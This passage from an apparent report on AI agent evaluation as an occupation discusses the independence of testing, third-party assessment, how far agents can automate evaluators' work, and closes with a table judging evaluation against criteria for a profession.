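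Independence is a separate issue from skill. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* describes a workshop at which Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, criticised how "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". A skilled team inside a company can find the faults in a harness, but it can't reassure a buyer who suspects the company of choosing favourable tests.

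Anthropic's experience suggests that everyday evaluation work is not becoming a separate profession. The company tried several arrangements and found it most effective for dedicated teams to own the core infrastructure while domain experts and product teams write most of the tasks and run the evaluations. It thinks evaluations should be as routine for product teams as *unit tests*, the small checks programmers write for their own code.

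Software testing developed in much the same way. It has specialists, textbooks and, since 2002, an international body that certifies testers. But anyone may test software without a certificate, and programmers write many of the tests. Specialist testers remain common where failures would be serious or the system is complicated. Testers are paid by the company whose product they test, and usually nobody objects, because a company that tests its product badly loses customers. An airline that tests its own AI booking agent is in a similar position, since it would bear much of the cost of wrong refunds.

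That reasoning fails when someone else is harmed. If a model helps an attacker break into a hospital's network, the hospital suffers more than the developer. Outside checks are most useful in such cases, which are also the ones that interest lawmakers. But the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect companies more than the public, presumably because a company could cite a weak audit in its defense after an accident.

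#### How much agents can take over

Agents already do part of evaluators' work. They help non-programmers write tasks, draft rubrics, generate extra tests, attack graders and scan transcripts. In *You should build evaluation engineers instead of evaluation sets*, a talk at Anthropic's 2026 developer conference, Ryhl (2026) argued that current methods are inadequate for agents that work for hours, and discussed evaluations that a coding agent can use to improve another system. If a coding agent can build a harness in an afternoon, a company has less reason to hire a specialist.

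The evidence doesn't yet support automating the whole job, because METR got poor results with evaluations designed by models and automated scans are unreliable. Both weaknesses may shrink as models improve, so they are weak reasons to expect the profession to last.

Wilensky thought that knowledge could be too vague or too narrow to support a profession. If the knowledge fits into a set of precise rules, other people can learn it quickly, or a machine can apply it. Much harness work is like this. Checking that a do-nothing agent fails, or that every trial reached the grader, takes a few lines of code once someone has thought of it. Choosing which claim a test should support, and deciding whether an unexpected solution is acceptable, is harder to reduce to rules.

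Automation also helps least with independence. If a developer had its own model write the tests, run them and grade the results, outsiders would have even less reason to trust the score than if employees had done it. Cheaper tests could therefore increase demand for people who can vouch for them. That demand would support a few evaluators with strong reputations and legal responsibility for their reports, but might not support many people who write tasks for a living.

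### A judgement on each criterion

| Criterion | Met by December 2026? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time work | Yes, for a small group | Specialist organisations and teams exist, but many evaluators have another main job |
| Body of knowledge | Partly | Methods are increasingly shared, but the Network's guide excludes agents |
| Training | No | People learn informally, and nothing is compulsory |
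| Associations | Partly | The Evaluator Forum represents twelve organisations, not individual practitioners |
| Certification | Barely | Certificates cover AI governance or medical AI, and the EU's scoring is still a proposal |
| Code of conduct | Partly | AEF-1 is in use, but it is voluntary and misses recent jobs and job offers |
| Control over who may practise | No | California's restriction starts in 2029 and covers only audits for compliance with state law |

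Agent evaluation is a specialised occupation but not yet a profession, and it will probably split into two kinds of work. Independent assessment of the most capable models is moving towards something like financial auditing, with accredited firms, conflict-of-interest rules and perhaps compulsory audits. Evaluation of ordinary products is more likely to follow software testing and remain a skill that many people need, though few have it as their job title. The clearest sign of a profession would be a rule requiring developers to give access to a qualified evaluator, along with a body that could bar evaluators for careless or dishonest work.
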